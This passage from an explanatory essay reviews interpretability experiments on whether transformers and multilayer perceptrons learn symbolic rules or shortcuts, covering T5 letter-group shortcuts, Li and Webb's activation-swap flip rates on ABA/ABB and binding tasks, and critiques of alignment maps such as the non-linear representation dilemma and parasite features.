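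To see when a network relies on a shortcut, Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues further trained T5, a transformer already trained on a large amount of text. They divided 20 letters into two groups. In one task, every palindrome in the training data used letters from the first group, and every non-palindrome used letters from the second. T5 could therefore succeed either by detecting palindromes or by checking which group the letters came from. The test swapped the groups, so the two methods gave opposite answers.

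The table shows accuracy on the flipped test and on an ordinary test, in which T5 trained on one group of letters and the other group appeared only in the test. The ranges cover the two kinds of item in each task. The last two columns show results when a small share of the training items broke the link between letters and answers.

| Task | New letters | Flipped letters | Flipped, 1% exceptions | Flipped, 10% exceptions |
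|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or reverse a sequence | 97–100% | 72–75% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Tell copies from reversals | 88–100% | 0% | 94–100% | 100% |
| Detect palindromes | 90–100% | 0–7% | 2–9% | 90–91% |
| Detect repeated letters | 96–100% | 8–10% | 12–27% | 10–30% |

Guessing would give 50% on the last three tasks, so scores near 0 mean that T5 was reliably using the letters. It could also learn the other rule, since it did well when the letters gave no clue. People might have used the letters too, but Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues didn't test any people.

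The result with the repeated letters is more informative. T5 still mostly followed the letters when 10% of the training items were exceptions, which a solver that used only the letters would get wrong.

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that copying went better because T5 writes its answer one token at a time and can look back at the input, which serves as an external memory. The network and its text might then form a symbolic system together, like GPT-6 Astra and its notes. A simpler explanation is that T5 didn't need to infer the rule from the letters, because each copying or reversing problem began with an explicit instruction, the word "copy" or "reverse".

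### Swapping one role for another

Li and Webb combined a similar change of vocabulary with an internal test. They trained transformers from scratch, using the design of GPT-2 Small, on ABA and ABB prompts with only one complete sequence, such as "ga ti ga, wo fe". The third token determines which rule applies, so they tried to change the role it represented while leaving the prompt alone:

1. They averaged the activations at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, then did the same for 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens.
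2. In a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average from the activations at the third token and added the ABB average. They did this in every layer at once.
3. They checked whether the network now gave the answer that ABB would require.

Here is the calculation with two numbers in place of the network's 768. Let the ABA average be (1, 0), the ABB average (0, 1), and the activations for the new prompt (1.3, 0.2). The swap gives

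(1.3, 0.2) − (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (0.3, 1.2)

The original activations differed from the ABA average by (0.3, 0.2), and the new ones differ from the ABB average by the same amount. The swap therefore keeps what is particular to this prompt, such as the identity of its tokens, and changes only the part that usually goes with the rule. The flip rate is the share of prompts where the network's answer switches to the one the other rule gives. If a network had a separate response for every combination of tokens, one fixed change would be unlikely to flip every answer.

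### Tying tokens to roles

Li and Webb then made a shortcut available by restricting some tokens to one role during training. For example, "ga" might fill only the A role and "ti" only the B role. If every token has a fixed role, the third token alone identifies the rule. The network can learn that "ga" in third position means ABA and "ti" means ABB, so it doesn't need to compare the third token with the first two.

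As the share of restricted tokens rose from 0 to 100%, accuracy on familiar kinds of prompt stayed near its maximum, but the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly 0. These networks would have looked the same in a test that checked only their answers to familiar prompts.

A behavioural test could still tell the networks apart. Li and Webb gave them prompts in which tokens restricted to role A during training filled role B, and vice versa. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained without restrictions did well on these prompts, but those trained with every token restricted failed. With a larger vocabulary, the networks did well regardless of how many tokens had been restricted.

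In this experiment, the accuracy and the flip rate are not directly comparable, because Li and Webb measured the flip rate on reversed prompts, while the near-perfect accuracy comes from familiar ones. A network that used the shortcut might already follow the wrong rule on a reversed prompt, leaving no correct answer for the swap to change. The low flip rate may therefore partly repeat the result of the behavioural test.

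On familiar prompts, a network with the shortcut might even have a high flip rate. If "ga" and similar tokens only ever fill role A, the ABA average is partly an average of those tokens. Replacing it with the ABB average could make "ga" look like a token that only fills role B, and the network would then switch rules without comparing any tokens. Measuring flip rates on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts would show whether this happens.

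### Variety and time

Vocabulary size had a large effect even without restricted tokens. Li and Webb trained each of these networks on two million prompts and measured the flip rate when accuracy first reached 95%. With V tokens, there are V × (V − 1) × 2 possible complete sequences, since each ordered pair of tokens can form an ABA or an ABB. Dividing two million by that number gives the average number of times each sequence appears in the training data.

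| Tokens in the vocabulary | Possible complete sequences | Average appearances of each | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,900 | 408 | 0% |
| 100 | 19,800 | 101 | 5% |
| 500 | 499,000 | 4 | Close to 100% |
| 10,000 | About 200 million | 0.01 | Close to 100% |

A network trained with 50 or 100 different tokens has many chances to learn what usually follows particular tokens, but one trained with 10,000 never sees most of the possible sequences, so it needs a method that works for new ones. Li and Webb conclude that variety in the training data makes networks more likely to develop symbolic mechanisms.

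Two of their other comparisons support this conclusion less strongly. The flip rate rose from nearly 0% with 200 training prompts to 100% with 100,000, but networks trained on very few prompts couldn't solve new ones. With 100 tokens, the flip rate was 5% with two rules and 95% with ten. But the ten rules used five-token patterns, such as ABCBA, while the two rules used three-token ones, so longer patterns might explain some of the increase.

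The networks with small vocabularies changed their method if training continued. With 50 tokens, the flip rate stayed low until long after accuracy had levelled off, then rose sharply, taking about 6.5 times as many training steps to rise as accuracy did. Wu and colleagues' network also learned a shortcut before it learned to follow variables, but its accuracy rose when it adopted the better method. Here, the change would have been almost invisible from accuracy alone.

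A much smaller transformer, with about half a million weights instead of 86 million, seemed to skip the shortcut. Its flip rate was already 96% when it reached 95% accuracy on the 50-token task, though it took longer than the large network to reach that accuracy. Li and Webb think the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. If so, a larger network may be less likely to use a general rule at first because it can also learn other solutions.

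Networks with the same architecture can also solve the same task in different ways, depending on how they learn. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) presents a theory of how plain feedforward networks judge whether two things are the same. In this theory, the networks ignore irrelevant perceptual details if training substantially reshapes their internal features, and remain sensitive to those details if it doesn't.

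### A network without attention

Li and Webb next removed features of the transformer that might help it use symbols. The standard design applies the same weights at every position, uses separate queries, keys and values, and compares tokens by multiplying queries with keys. With a vocabulary of 10,000, the flip rate was still 100% without the shared weights or without the separate queries, keys and values, and about 90% without the multiplication.

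They then trained a multilayer perceptron, a feedforward network without attention. It received the whole prompt as one list of numbers and passed it through four hidden layers. It needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer, but its flip rate was 100% in all five runs.

Li and Webb conclude that symbolic mechanisms don't depend on a special architecture, but the flip rate may be too weak a sign of such mechanisms. One reason to suspect this is that the swap covered more of the multilayer perceptron than of the transformer. In the transformer, Li and Webb changed only the activations at the third token, which can't contain information about later tokens. The multilayer perceptron doesn't keep positions separate, so they had to add the difference to the entire hidden state. This could have changed a later signal that chooses between the last two tokens, without changing any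 representation of the third token's role.

The flip rate tests what a network does after it identifies the rule, but not how it identifies the rule. A network could look up each complete sequence in memory, as Block's machine looks up conversations, and record the result as a single "ABA" or "ABB" signal. Swapping that signal would flip the answer every time, even though the network had no general way to recognise either pattern.

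The reversed prompts are better evidence, because such a network would do poorly on them. With 10,000 tokens, the multilayer perceptron answered them perfectly even when each token had appeared in only one role in training. In an ABA prompt, it had to copy the fourth token, and in the reversed prompts that token had never appeared in fourth place during training. The network has separate weights for each position, so links learned between particular tokens in other positions wouldn't have helped. It therefore probably applies a general rule to whatever token is there, although links between the components of tokens could still contribute.

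If both networks use general rules, they probably carry them out differently. In the transformer, Li and Webb found three heads that behaved like the symbol abstraction heads in large language models, but neither of the other two kinds of head that Yang and colleagues described. They suggest that training on more varied rules might produce the missing kinds. The transformer applied the rule by gradually changing the activations at the end of the prompt. Simple classifiers could identify the role of each of the last two tokens from activations in the early layers, and which of the two was the right answer from activations in the later layers. A multilayer perceptron has no heads, and Li and Webb leave open how it solves the task.

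Li and Webb found a similar pattern in a task that required binding. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", a network had to answer "tall". The real prompts used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so the network couldn't learn the pairings in advance. Here, they swapped the average activations for questions about the first pair with those for questions about the second, and checked whether the network gave the other person's attribute.

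Both the transformer and a deeper multilayer perceptron had flip rates of 100%. The rate was only 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens, but it was at or near 100% with every larger vocabulary tested. Making each token always a person or always an attribute lowered the rate from 100% to 44%, a smaller drop than in the ABA task. The drop may be smaller because this restriction doesn't determine the answer. Even if "tall" is always an attribute, it could belong to either Alice or Bob.

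### Whether any network could pass a swap

A more general objection is that an experimenter with enough freedom can make a swap succeed in any network. Many internal tests use an alignment map, a reversible function that translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. The experimenter translates the activations, replaces the value of one variable, translates back, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

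*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm will fit almost any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the activations preserve all the information about the input and that some pattern of activations can produce each output. Under these assumptions, the map itself can recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce activations that make the network give that answer.

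Sutter and colleagues tried this on the name task, in which a model has to say who received something. They proposed an algorithm with a variable for the order of the names, and trained complicated maps to fit it to language models with random weights. The swaps worked 100% of the time, although these models couldn't do the task. With linear maps that could only rotate or reflect the activations, the swaps worked nearly every time only in the fully trained model.

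This objection has little force against Li and Webb's swap. They calculated two averages and used the same difference between them for every prompt that followed a given rule. Because they didn't train a map to produce flips, the swap could not calculate the answer itself. They also tested the swap on new prompts, a useful safeguard because Sutter and colleagues' complicated maps did badly on names that were not in their training data.

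Using a linear map is not enough to prevent misleading results, however. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that even a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that reflects something about the input and one that controls the output. In Pythia-1b, a small language model, they trained a map that appeared to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. When they used the map to swap "woman" into a sentence about a man, the model leaned towards "are" instead of "is". English verbs don't change number with the subject's gender, so the map itself had linked the two directions.

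In another, more worrying case, Sutter and colleagues trained a map to find the carried 1 in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Swapping its value changed the tens digit as expected, but removing that part of the activations only lowered accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. This small drop is strong evidence that the map had not found the model's usual method, although other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss.

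Li and Webb's averages are less likely to create a false link. All the sentences in the gender experiment had singular subjects, so the average difference between "man" and "woman" sentences should contain little that affects whether the verb is singular or plural. Similarly, the difference between the ABA and ABB averages contains only things that vary with the rule, but it could still include something the network doesn't normally use. To exclude this possibility, Li and Webb would have to remove the difference from the activations and test whether the network could still tell the rules apart.

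A fixed linear swap is more likely to miss a variable than to detect one that isn't there. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a non-linearly stored variable that affected the output of a pretrained large language model. But it describes small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations were clearly non-linear. Li and Webb's networks were also small and trained on a single task. A flip rate near 0 could therefore mean that a network has no general representation of the role, or that it has one that can't be changed by adding a fixed vector.
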